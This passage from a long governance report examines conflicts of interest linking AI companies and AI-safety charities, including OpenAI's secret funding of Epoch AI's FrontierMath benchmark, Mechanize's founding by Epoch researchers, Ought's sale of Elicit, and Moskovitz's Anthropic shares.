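OpenAI could disclose more than the rule requires, and the SEC's staff could press it to do so. Accounting rules separately require a company to report totals for related parties, but these totals can obscure a founder's interests. In the first quarter of 2026, 45% of OpenAI's spending went to related parties, according to 新智元's account of the confidential filing. That group includes Microsoft, a major shareholder and major supplier, so readers can learn little about Altman's companies from the percentage.

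OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain* explains that a confidential submission lets the SEC comment on a company's disclosures, and the company revise them, before investors see the document. The SEC may therefore have examined descriptions of these deals that the public and the charity's beneficiaries cannot read.

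On 11 September Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that it would be "an ill-advised moment" because of concerns about AI safety, and that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). Market conditions may also have played a part, since The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay after SpaceX's volatile listing.

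The delay postpones disclosure but would not necessarily reduce it much. A prospectus generally covers related-party deals from the last three full financial years and the current one. If OpenAI files publicly in 2027 with complete accounts for 2026, it would have to disclose deals going back to January 2024, including the first Helion agreement. A 2028 filing would go back only to January 2025, so OpenAI could omit that agreement unless it was still in force or had led to a new one.

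## Epoch AI: a benchmark paid for by OpenAI and a start-up founded by its staff

OpenAI also buys work from nonprofits, and a prospectus would not necessarily list those purchases. In 2024 it commissioned a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research charity founded in 2022 that studies trends in AI and tests what models can do. As far as is known, OpenAI was only a customer and had no power over Epoch, so the tax rules on insiders would not apply to the sale. Critics objected to the secrecy around the deal. Three months later Tamay Besiroglu, the Epoch co-founder who had answered them, announced that he and two colleagues were starting a company to automate people's jobs.

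### What OpenAI bought

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a standard set of math problems for comparing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, which can take a specialist hours or days to solve. A model submits a short program that produces its answer, and a computer marks the answer right or wrong.

When Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, leading models could solve at most 2% of its problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper that same day.

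Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed the terms in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It could also see the solutions, except those for a planned holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

| | Most of the 300 problems | Holdout set | FrontierMath: Open Problems (July 2026) |
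|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | OpenAI | OpenAI | Epoch |
| Who sees the problems | Epoch and OpenAI, apart from a few public examples | Epoch and OpenAI | Everyone |
| Who holds the solutions or checking programs | Epoch and OpenAI | Epoch | Epoch and any buyer |

OpenAI's access was valuable even if it never trained a model on the problems, because a developer can build many small versions of a model, test each one and keep the changes that raise the score. OpenAI could run such tests whenever it liked, while its rivals had to wait for Epoch to test their models.

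### What the mathematicians knew

Epoch asked contributors to sign confidentiality agreements and to keep the problems out of email and online editors. Many contributors believed that only Epoch would hold the answers. In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a complaint about the secrecy, on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Some readers argued that contributors had thought they were helping to detect dangerous abilities in AI but had instead given OpenAI a target to aim for.

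Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He said the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing both who was paying and that OpenAI had access to the data. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, but it had not done so systematically and had not named the laboratory.

Epoch later described a narrower restriction. It said it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, but had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company had sponsored the work. The contract therefore explains why Epoch did not name OpenAI to the mathematicians, but not why many of them did not know an AI company was involved.

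OpenAI shares responsibility for the delay. Epoch asked for permission to name the company before the November launch but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. In the six weeks between the launch and the announcement, the benchmark looked like an independent test to the public.

A mathematician who would have refused to work for OpenAI could argue that Epoch misled her by not telling her that OpenAI was funding the benchmark. But she was paid for her problems, so she might struggle to show a financial loss. Her complaint would mainly be about consent, and Epoch has accepted that it should have told contributors more.

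### The promise not to train on the problems

Besiroglu also said Epoch had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the material to train its models. Readers urged him to get it in writing. One contributor doubted a written agreement would help, because outsiders could not check what OpenAI trained on.

A written promise would still have been better than a spoken one. Spoken agreements can bind companies, but Epoch would have to prove what the two sides said, and many commercial contracts state that the written text is the whole agreement. Writing the promise down might also have led the two sides to decide whether OpenAI could use the problems to compare unfinished models. Besiroglu did not mention this use when he described the promise.

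Nat McAleese, then at OpenAI, said the company "did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3". According to bruce, a pseudonymous writer who collected both sides' statements on the Effective Altruism Forum, McAleese said OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after finalizing its training data and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. If so, the score was fair. But his statement does not cover later models, and outsiders cannot confirm it.

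The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and asked the company to reveal its arrangements with Epoch (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*).

### The holdout set

Epoch's main safeguard, the holdout set, did not yet exist, although Besiroglu's first comments implied that it did. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said his team was still developing it and could not vouch for o3's score until the set was ready.

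The economist Paul Romer objected that even the finished set would not be fully independent. He wanted Epoch to test o3 on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he pointed out that OpenAI would own the holdout problems too. It could pay mathematicians to solve them, although that would be deliberate cheating and would involve people who might expose it.

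The set's size also limits what it can show. A model that can really solve 25% of such problems would score between about 13% and 37% on 50 of them in 95% of tests. If both sets were equally hard, a score of 5% would suggest that the model had an unfair advantage on the rest of the benchmark, but a score of 18% would be very weak evidence because it falls within that range.

Epoch's scores for OpenAI's models have differed from OpenAI's own. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have given its models better tools or more computing power, or used different problems. OpenAI's early tests covered 180 problems, while Epoch's covered 290. Any of these differences could produce a gap in scores without cheating.

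### Whether anyone subsidised OpenAI

Epoch has not published how much OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. One LessWrong commenter estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, based on Epoch's job advertisements, which offered $300 to $1,000 per problem. If OpenAI paid less than the work cost, Epoch's donors made up the difference. Epoch says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, to avoid subsidising its partners, but outsiders cannot check whether it did so here.

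In March 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave Epoch $70,000 to improve the benchmark. The grant was for further testing and a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians could do on some of the problems. Open Philanthropy classed it as work on the risks of advanced AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*. The better-calibrated test benefited OpenAI and everyone else who reads the scores.

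The mathematicians may have subsidised OpenAI too, since some people charge a charity less than they would charge a company. If they had known OpenAI was the buyer and so asked for another $500 a problem, the 300 problems would have cost $150,000 more. OpenAI also gained credibility from Epoch's name, because a record score on its own private test would have impressed fewer people.

### What Epoch discloses now

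In January 2025, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It has largely changed its public disclosure practice. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current results page, states that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. When Musk's company xAI paid Epoch to test the Grok 4 model in 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment. It also said it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish the result whatever it was.

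The charity also now discloses more about its finances. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more and names its corporate clients. An early 2025 version, *Our Funding*, listed only donations above $100,000 and left out a small 2024 benchmark project for Anthropic that the current page includes.

Epoch's funding disclosures still have gaps. Epoch gives amounts for most grants but not for its contracts with AI companies, so readers cannot tell how much it depends on OpenAI. It may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000, which is hard to reconcile with its commitment to disclose "any research sponsorship" from industry. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath, but Epoch mentions this in a footnote to its January 2025 statement and not on the funding page.

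Epoch also changed who owns its work. It alone owns *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a newer benchmark of unsolved problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, anyone may buy the programs that check the answers, although OpenAI was the only buyer when the benchmark launched in July 2026. OpenAI may still have an advantage, but its rivals can now remove it by buying the same programs.

In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of the original benchmark's 350 problems and removed another 12, so the changes affected 42% of them. Epoch lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 work with OpenAI, so OpenAI probably paid for at least some of the checking.

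### Three researchers found Mechanize

On 17 April 2025, Besiroglu and two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that would build what AI developers need to automate all work. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) called the potential market "absurdly large" because workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. The investors included Friedman, who had paid for the FrontierMath pilot, and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe.

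Mechanize now sells training environments to leading AI laboratories, starting with software engineering. For example, a model might have to fix a bug in a simulated company's software. A program grades the result, and the grade serves as a reward that makes successful behaviour more likely. The FrontierMath benchmark also consists of hard tasks that are graded automatically, but it is used to measure models rather than improve them. Experience in designing either benchmarks or training environments is useful for designing the other.

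Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* reports that investors, including the OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo, valued Mechanize at $500 million in April 2026. Mechanize's website does not name its customers, but if OpenAI is one of them, D'Angelo has another conflict of interest to declare.

### What they took with them

Barnett had already left Epoch when the company launched, but Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay "for another month or so", according to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025). During that time, they could see Epoch's unpublished work while they had their own company. In January, Epoch was developing a benchmark of how well AI models use computers, and computer use was one of the first skills Mechanize said it would simulate.

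There is no public evidence that unpublished data or code moved from Epoch to the start-up. Barnett said the founders did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs in any substantial way. A critic objected that words such as "meaningful" left room for some use. Barnett replied that nobody had produced evidence of wrongdoing. That is a fair answer to an accusation of theft, but it does not show that Epoch took precautions during the overlap.

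Epoch has no known financial tie to Mechanize. It is not among the investors the company named, and Barnett said none of the donations that supported his earlier work went into the company. Epoch invests in AI and chip stocks, but Mechanize is privately held. Epoch reposted the launch announcement on social media and wished the founders luck, which gave the company some free publicity at most.

### The dispute over safety money

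Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu on X, "You are a traitor". Other critics said that donors worried about AI had paid the founders' salaries and helped them build their reputations and their understanding of where AI was heading. These critics objected that the founders then used these advantages to speed up AI, which many of those donors wanted to avoid.

Some critics argued that a forecasting group needs staff who disagree about how dangerous AI is, because a like-minded team tends to miss its own mistakes. If researchers who doubt the danger leave to profit from what they learned, these critics warned, donors may pressure such groups to hire only people who share their fears, and the forecasts will get worse.

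Defenders replied that Epoch's research was mostly public, so AI companies could use it whether or not the founders left. The three had argued in podcasts and online that the usual case for AI risk was weak. Defenders also said that Epoch studied AI and had never promised to campaign for safety.

Epoch's own statements mostly support them. It now describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good, and says some of its projects may speed AI up. Its early 2025 funding page did not include that passage and used the phrase "responsible development of AI". A donor could have read that phrase as a commitment to caution, though it is too vague to count as a promise.

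Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said he helped found it to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and grew more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. One critic pointed out that in early 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025. It might therefore have spent donations after its leaders' views changed, and the critic asked whether it should have offered to return some of the money. The case for a refund is weak if the donors were paying for data and forecasts, because Epoch kept producing them.

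The complaints differ in kind:

- **Use of Epoch's confidential data, or work for Mechanize on Epoch's time, would be a legal wrong.** Nobody has shown that either happened. As a co-founder and senior manager, Besiroglu was probably a disqualified person under section 4958. If Epoch had given his company valuable data free of charge, the transfer could have been an excess benefit.
- **A breach of an understanding with donors is possible but poorly supported.** Coefficient's first grant, of $1.96 million in 2022, was for general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*. The grantmaker placed it in its programme on AI risk, but the published description sets no condition about slowing AI or where staff might work later.
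- **The charge of treason is a disagreement about AI.** Elmore thinks that automating work quickly is dangerous, while the founders expect it to make people richer. Their jobs at Epoch did not oblige them to agree with her.

Coefficient has kept funding Epoch. It had given about $13.3 million by March 2025, and gave another $8.5 million in April, the month Mechanize launched. In 2026 it gave $26.1 million, more than in all the earlier years combined. Coefficient may have disliked the founders' decision, but it evidently did not think Epoch had betrayed it. The FrontierMath contributors have a stronger complaint than the donors, because Epoch has admitted keeping relevant facts from many of them.

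### What grant and employment terms could have changed

**Grant terms** would have helped most with FrontierMath. If Epoch's donors had forbidden secret sponsors, Epoch could have told OpenAI that it would lose its main funding unless it could name the company. Besiroglu later said Epoch should have made openness with contributors non-negotiable, and a grant condition would have made it easier to insist on that. Donors could also have required Epoch to give every developer access to its benchmarks on the same terms. That might have ended the deal, because OpenAI might not have paid for a test that its rivals could also use.

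Grant terms would have been less effective against Mechanize because they bind the charity, not its employees. Before paying the $8.5 million, Coefficient could have asked Epoch to report senior departures. With advance notice, Coefficient could have delayed the payment or asked who would replace Besiroglu. But a condition that cut off funding whenever a researcher joined an AI company would punish Epoch for something it could not prevent. Epoch's list gives only the month of the grant, so it is unclear whether the money came before or after Mechanize's launch. It is also unclear whether Coefficient knew the founders' plans.

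**Ownership of unpublished work** is a clearer control. Under US copyright law, an employer generally owns what its employees write as part of their jobs, and a confidentiality agreement can protect data and ideas that copyright does not cover. Mechanize would have needed a licence to use Epoch's private code or unfinished computer-use benchmark. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked at the time whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks.

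Mechanize could have paid Epoch in shares. If Epoch had licensed something to Mechanize for 5% of the company and kept that percentage until April 2026, its stake would have been worth $25 million, slightly more than Coefficient's largest grant to Epoch. But Mechanize's founders would have had little reason to offer a stake if, as Barnett says, they did not need Epoch's work. Epoch could not have charged them for their own skills or for research it had already published.

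**Notice of outside ventures** would probably have mattered most during the founders' last months at Epoch. A rule requiring staff to report a planned company as soon as they sought investors or co-founders would have let Epoch close their access to unpublished data and take them off dealings with AI laboratories, which were potential customers for the new company. Besiroglu publicly defended Epoch's contract with OpenAI three months before Mechanize's launch. There is no evidence that he was planning Mechanize then or that it affected the contract, but a dated notice would have helped settle the question. Epoch's employment terms are not public, so it may have had such a rule.

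**Cooling-off periods** are common in government, where former officials may have to wait before lobbying their old departments. Mechanize is in San Francisco, and California bans most non-compete clauses, including, since 2024, those in contracts signed elsewhere. The ban would probably have voided any clause Epoch used to stop the three from starting an AI company for a year. Epoch could have enforced such a clause more easily in some other states, but as a charity that publishes research, it might have struggled to show that a seller of training environments was its competitor.

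The ban restricts what an employer can demand of people after they leave. Epoch could still have forbidden its staff to run a competing business while they worked there, and enforced their duty to keep its secrets afterwards. It could also have adopted a cooling-off rule against buying from, selling to or promoting a former employee's company for a year. That rule would have prevented the supportive repost, but Mechanize could still have opened on the same day with the same founders.

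## Safety nonprofits and grantmakers with personal ties to AI companies

Epoch AI has no known stake in Mechanize, the company its researchers founded. Ought, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, lost most of its staff to a start-up 19 months before Mechanize was founded, but it sold the start-up its technology, kept some of the start-up's shares and announced the deal publicly. Dan Hendrycks also made a public announcement in 2024, when he gave up his shares in a security company while running the Center for AI Safety. In 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy disclosed its leader's family ties to OpenAI when it announced a $30 million grant.

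### Ought's sale of Elicit

Ought studied how machine learning could help people reason about open-ended questions. Its main product was Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find papers, extract the important information and organise it by concept. In September 2023, Ought announced that it had spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, "selling its IP and transferring most of its staff" (Ought, 2023). Elicit said more than 200,000 researchers were using the product every month.

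Three Ought directors, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, approved the sale. According to Ought, none of them had a conflict of interest in the new company, nonprofit lawyers advised them, and they had an independent valuation of the intellectual property. If the directors also kept a written record, those steps would probably qualify the sale for the federal presumption of fairness. But they did not publish the price, the valuation or the size of Ought's stake, so outsiders can judge only the procedure.

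The valuation covered the technology but not the people who built it, and the two are hard to separate. Suppose Elicit's code was worth $6 million to the team that wrote it and $2 million to a buyer who would have to hire new engineers. An appraiser estimating the market price might well choose $2 million, because no other bidder could count on getting the team. The staff's readiness to leave would then lower the price of the technology they wanted to take with them.

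Shares can give the charity part of that difference, because their value depends on what the team does with the technology. They also make the price harder to check, because if Ought took shares as payment, somebody had to value the shares as well as the code. Ought mentions an independent valuation only of the code.

The value of a stake also depends on the type of share. Elicit raised $9 million from investors, and investors in start-ups usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Suppose Ought held 20% of the company in ordinary shares, the investors held 30% in preferred shares, and a buyer paid $15 million for the company. The investors would take back their $9 million, and Ought would get two-sevenths of the remaining $6 million. That is about $1.7 million, rather than the $3 million that 20% of the sale price would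 be.

The directors had a reasonable case for selling. They said the new structure would let Elicit raise money and grow, and that the sale was prudent for Ought on financial grounds alone. Ought's tax data supports the point about raising money to grow. In the year to February 2023, Ought had revenue of $5.1 million and expenses of $3.1 million, according to Intellispect, a website that reproduces charities' filings. Its expenses had grown by about 83% a year over six years. At that rate, they would have passed $10 million within two more years, which is a lot for donors to provide every year.

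After the sale, Ought expected to do very little for a few years. It said it might resume its work if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors. Ought's future therefore depends on a company run largely by its former employees, and a charity with minimal operations is badly placed to monitor such an investment. If Elicit issued new shares cheaply to its managers, Ought's directors would have to notice and object. The independent directors protected Ought in the sale, but its protection since then depends on the rights they negotiated, such as access to Elicit's accounts or a right to buy into later funding rounds, and Ought has not said whether it has any such rights.

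### Dan Hendrycks, Gray Swan and SB 1047

Hendrycks is executive and research director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024. He also co-founded and held shares in Gray Swan, a company that announced its public launch on 16 July that year, while lawmakers were considering the bill.

Three days later, Sanjana Friedman reported in the news site Pirate Wires (2024) that Hendrycks could have a significant conflict of interest. The Center's lobbying arm had helped draft the bill, and Gray Swan offered compliance tools that seemed well suited to producing the audit data it would require. Friedman also reported that the Center had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy. She alleged that Hendrycks might profit from a law his own organisation was promoting, but did not allege that money had passed from the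 Center to Gray Swan.

Gray Swan replied that it was not an AI compliance auditor and would not become one, and that its business model did not depend on the bill. It said Hendrycks had decided to give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. Fortune (2024) reported that he also announced this on X. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

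Gray Swan's reply answers only part of the allegation, because a company can profit from an audit requirement without doing audits. Developers and auditors may buy its testing tools. But Gray Swan's competitors would have benefited too, and the company had barely launched. Hendrycks also gave up his shares while the bill could still become law, which would make little sense if he planned to profit from it.

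Divestment suited this conflict better than the other controls would have. Without shares, Hendrycks no longer stood to make money from Gray Swan if the bill passed. An appraisal would not have helped, because the Center sold nothing to Gray Swan. Hendrycks could hardly have recused himself from the bill, since he was one of its best-known supporters.

How much of a founder's conflict of interest divestment removes depends on where the shares go. If he sells them, he keeps the proceeds, including any gain that his nonprofit's lobbying has already produced. If he returns them to the company and it cancels them, his co-founders' stakes grow. For example, if he gives up a 20% stake, another founder's 20% becomes 25%. He may be willing to help his co-founders in this way if they are friends he still advises.

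An unpaid adviser also gives the company his time. If the head of a nonprofit earns $200,000 and spends half a day of each working week on a company's product, the nonprofit supplies about $20,000 of labour a year, unless he does that work in the evenings. Hendrycks advises Musk's company xAI on safety under a similar arrangement. He told Time that he holds no equity in xAI and takes a salary of $1 a year, to avoid conflicts of interest. The Center could reasonably regard advice that makes xAI's models safer as part of its charitable work. In that case, its board should decide how much of its director's time to spend on it, because xAI pays the same $1 however much of his time it uses and has no financial reason to ask for less.

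The Center's computing cluster is easier to value than its director's time. Outside researchers can use the cluster free for AI safety work. A university researcher with a second job at a company might get access for her academic work and then run the company's experiments on the same account. At $2 an hour per chip, using 64 chips for 30 days would be worth about $92,000. The Center could prevent this by approving projects rather than people, requiring users to publish their results, and checking what the chips are running.

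Divestment would make such a case harder to pursue under section 4958. If no insider of the charity owns part of the company, giving the company free computing time is not an excess benefit, even though the charity loses just as much. The IRS would have to rely on the more general requirement that a charity serve public rather than private interests.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it recommended granting $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, which was then purely a nonprofit. OpenAI spent $28.7 million that year, so one year's payment would have covered about a third of its costs.

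Open Philanthropy (2017) said openly that it wanted influence at OpenAI more than it wanted to fund research. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a broader partnership. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with another director. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

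Few grantmakers publish disclosures as personal as Open Philanthropy's. Under the heading "Relationship disclosures", it reported that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

The disclosure looks more serious given the rest of the announcement. Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its criteria, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI, so OpenAI's own employees may have helped persuade Open Philanthropy that it was worth funding. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations, which was a partial check. It did not say whether Karnofsky, Amodei or Christiano had stepped back from any part of the decision.

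Readers learned of the ties when Open Philanthropy announced its recommendation, but only the couple funding the grant could have refused to pay. Tax law offered no remedy either, because OpenAI was a charity with no shareholders. The people with ties to Karnofsky could gain salaries and influence from the grant, but not a stake in a company.

That changed in March 2019, when OpenAI moved its employees into a company whose profits they could share. Karnofsky stayed on the nonprofit's board until 2021. The 2017 disclosure could not cover interests that did not yet exist. The grant was for general support, so it did not require OpenAI to remain a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy got no equity for its money, whereas an early investor who put $30 million into the new company could have received up to $3 billion under the original profit cap.

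In August 2017, five months after the grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such relationships and removed most of its earlier disclosures from its website. If it had made the grant that autumn, the public might never have learned which of the people involved shared a house.

### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which raised its first $124 million in 2021. Moskovitz was among the investors and became a non-voting observer on its board. Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025), when he was already married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky, the grantmaker's former leader, had therefore acquired a financial interest in Anthropic through his wife, and Moskovitz, its main donor, had acquired one by buying shares.

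Anthropic's flotation made the size of the first interest public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, lists Daniela Amodei as president and chairperson of the board. Each of the seven co-founders held about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The company listed on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the offering price. That implies each held about $20 billion and would keep $4 billion.

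In early 2025, before Anthropic's listing, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares in the company into a nonprofit that would reinvest the returns. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) puts the stake at $500 million. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, told The New York Times that the couple did not want to profit personally from selling the stock. He declined to name the nonprofit, according to a long extract from the article that Matrice Jacobine (2026) posted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The shares were worth billions by the time of the listing.

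This commitment is much firmer than the co-founders' promise, which Canelakes (2026) describes in her title as *'Voluntary, revocable'*. A nonprofit generally cannot return its assets to a donor for private use, and creditors are also less likely to reach the shares. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, funded work on AI risk, had invested $500 million in Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, its stake sold for $884 million, and the money went towards repaying its customers.

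Without the nonprofit's name, outsiders can't tell which rules apply to it. A private foundation would face the 5% payout rule and the ban on self-dealing, and would have to list its investments in a public return. A donor-advised fund has no annual payout requirement and publishes no accounts of its own.

Anthropic's prospectus would not necessarily identify the nonprofit either. Securities rules require a company to list its directors, its top executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, 5% of the whole company is $75 billion. An observer is not a director, so the list could omit a holding worth a few billion dollars unless the nonprofit sold shares in the offering. However, Anthropic should have to report Karnofsky's employment if it pays him more than $120,000 a year, because the SEC's rule on related-party transactions covers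 executives' spouses.

Charities that own Anthropic shares do not always control the votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the exhibits to the registration statement include two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities, which may or may not include Moskovitz's nonprofit. A charity that signs such a proxy keeps the money its shares earn but gives up its say in how the company behaves, which might be a serious loss for one concerned with AI safety. In practice, the votes would have had little effect, because a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board.

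Moskovitz told The New York Times, for its article on the day of the listing, that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing". Anthropic's shares would probably fall if it took his advice. His statement is decent evidence that the holding has not silenced him, but weaker evidence about whether grantees who depend on his money feel equally free to speak.

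### Coefficient's policy and its future donors

Coefficient Giving now manages conflicts of interest internally. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates or recommends a grant to keep a list of financial interests and close relationships that might matter, including those with relatives, romantic partners, close friends and former employers, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team then proposes a remedy, which may be telling the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or having the investigator withdraw.

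Karnofsky's engagement and his housemates would clearly have belonged on such a list in 2017. The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests that they act as observers instead, so the board seat central to the OpenAI grant would have needed a special justification.

A private list may be more complete than a public one, because people will tell a lawyer about a romantic relationship they would not make public. But outsiders cannot check how Coefficient uses the list. The legal team also consults the organisation's leadership before it recommends a remedy. That step works less well if the leader has the conflict, as Karnofsky did.

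The policy is more lenient on investments than on relationships. Staff may not trade on inside information or trade shares in companies on a restricted list. As summarised, the rule would stop an employee from buying shares in an AI company on that list, but it does not require her to sell shares she already has and might even prevent her from selling them.

The policy covers team members and does not mention donors' holdings. This gap is growing for Coefficient. Moskovitz and Tuna have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, but Anthropic's executives also favour it. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* predicts that it will be one of the two main channels for new AI fortunes, alongside the OpenAI Foundation. If Anthropic's co-founders gave Coefficient a tenth of the $112 billion they have pledged, it would receive $11.2 billion,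 more than five years of spending at its current rate of about $2 billion a year. A 20% fall in Anthropic's shares before the gift would reduce that amount by $2.2 billion.

Many of Anthropic's employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Until then, Coefficient is deciding whether to fund people who may criticise Anthropic or try to regulate it, while Coefficient's prospective donors wait to learn what their shares will be worth. This could affect its decisions even if no one asks for favourable treatment. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that organisations hoping for this money are wary after FTX's collapse in 2022, when bankruptcy led to demands for the return of grants. Transformer also receives funding from Coefficient, which suggests that disinterested observers are hard to find in this field.

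AI safety is a small field, and a director who is independent in one deal may have close ties to the parties in the next. Christiano's career is another example. In 2017 he was one of the OpenAI researchers advising Open Philanthropy. In 2023 he was an independent director approving Ought's sale, and he has sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board since September 2026. These roles don't mean he had a stake in Elicit.

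### What each control removes

To see how the four controls differ, suppose the head of a charity owns 10% of a software company, and the charity pays the company $1 million more than its product is worth. For simplicity, assume the company's shareholders gain the full overpayment.

| Control | Head's gain from the overpayment | Charity's loss | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | $100,000 | $1 million | The whole conflict, unless someone with power over the deal acts |
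| Divestment before the deal | None | $1 million | Friendships, advisory work, and loyalty to whoever now owns the shares |
| Shares moved to a charitable vehicle | None personally | $1 million, though another nonprofit gains $100,000 | A wish to see the vehicle grow, and perhaps influence over its grants |
| Accurate independent valuation, which the board follows | None | None | The stake itself, which may still rise when the company announces the contract |

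Only the valuation directly protects the charity's money, but it requires a price to check. An appraiser could value the code Ought had to sell, but Open Philanthropy was choosing a grantee and the Center's lobbying arm was supporting a bill, so neither had a price to appraise. Disclosure could apply in all three cases, but it changes nothing unless it reaches someone who can refuse the deal, preferably in advance. Ought and Open Philanthropy told the public only after they had decided.

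Divestment would not have suited Elicit, because a start-up that cannot give its staff shares will struggle to hire. Ought's directors instead accepted that the departing employees would have a financial interest and excluded them from the decision. For someone who wants to lobby for a law, giving up their shares is usually simpler than proving that the shares don't influence them.

Holding shares in a charitable vehicle suits a donor who wants his investment to fund more grants, but it also leaves the most room for disagreement about whether he has a conflict of interest. Moskovitz gains no private wealth if Anthropic's shares rise, but the causes he supports may gain billions, and a committed philanthropist might care about that as much as other investors care about their own wealth. Selling the shares and donating the cash would have ended that interest, but it would also have meant missing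 the later rise in their value.

These controls also differ in who can impose them. A board can refuse to sell without a valuation, and an employer can make divestment a condition of a job. A grantmaker has much less power over the person who funds it. Coefficient's published policy would not have required Moskovitz to give up his Anthropic shares.

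## What studies of many charities show about these controls

Most of the cases above are known only because somebody disclosed a deal, sued over it or talked to a reporter, so they cannot show how often charities do business with insiders, or whether charities with better policies lose less. Surveys and tax returns offer some evidence on both points, but for charities in general rather than AI groups.

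### How often charities trade with their directors

Ostrower (2007), in *Nonprofit Governance in the United States*, analysed a survey that the Urban Institute, a Washington research group, mailed to the chief executives of American public charities in 2005. Of those surveyed, 5,115 (41%) replied. Over the previous two years, 21% of the charities had bought or rented goods, services or property from a board member or an affiliated company. Among charities that spent more than $10 million a year, the share was over 41%.

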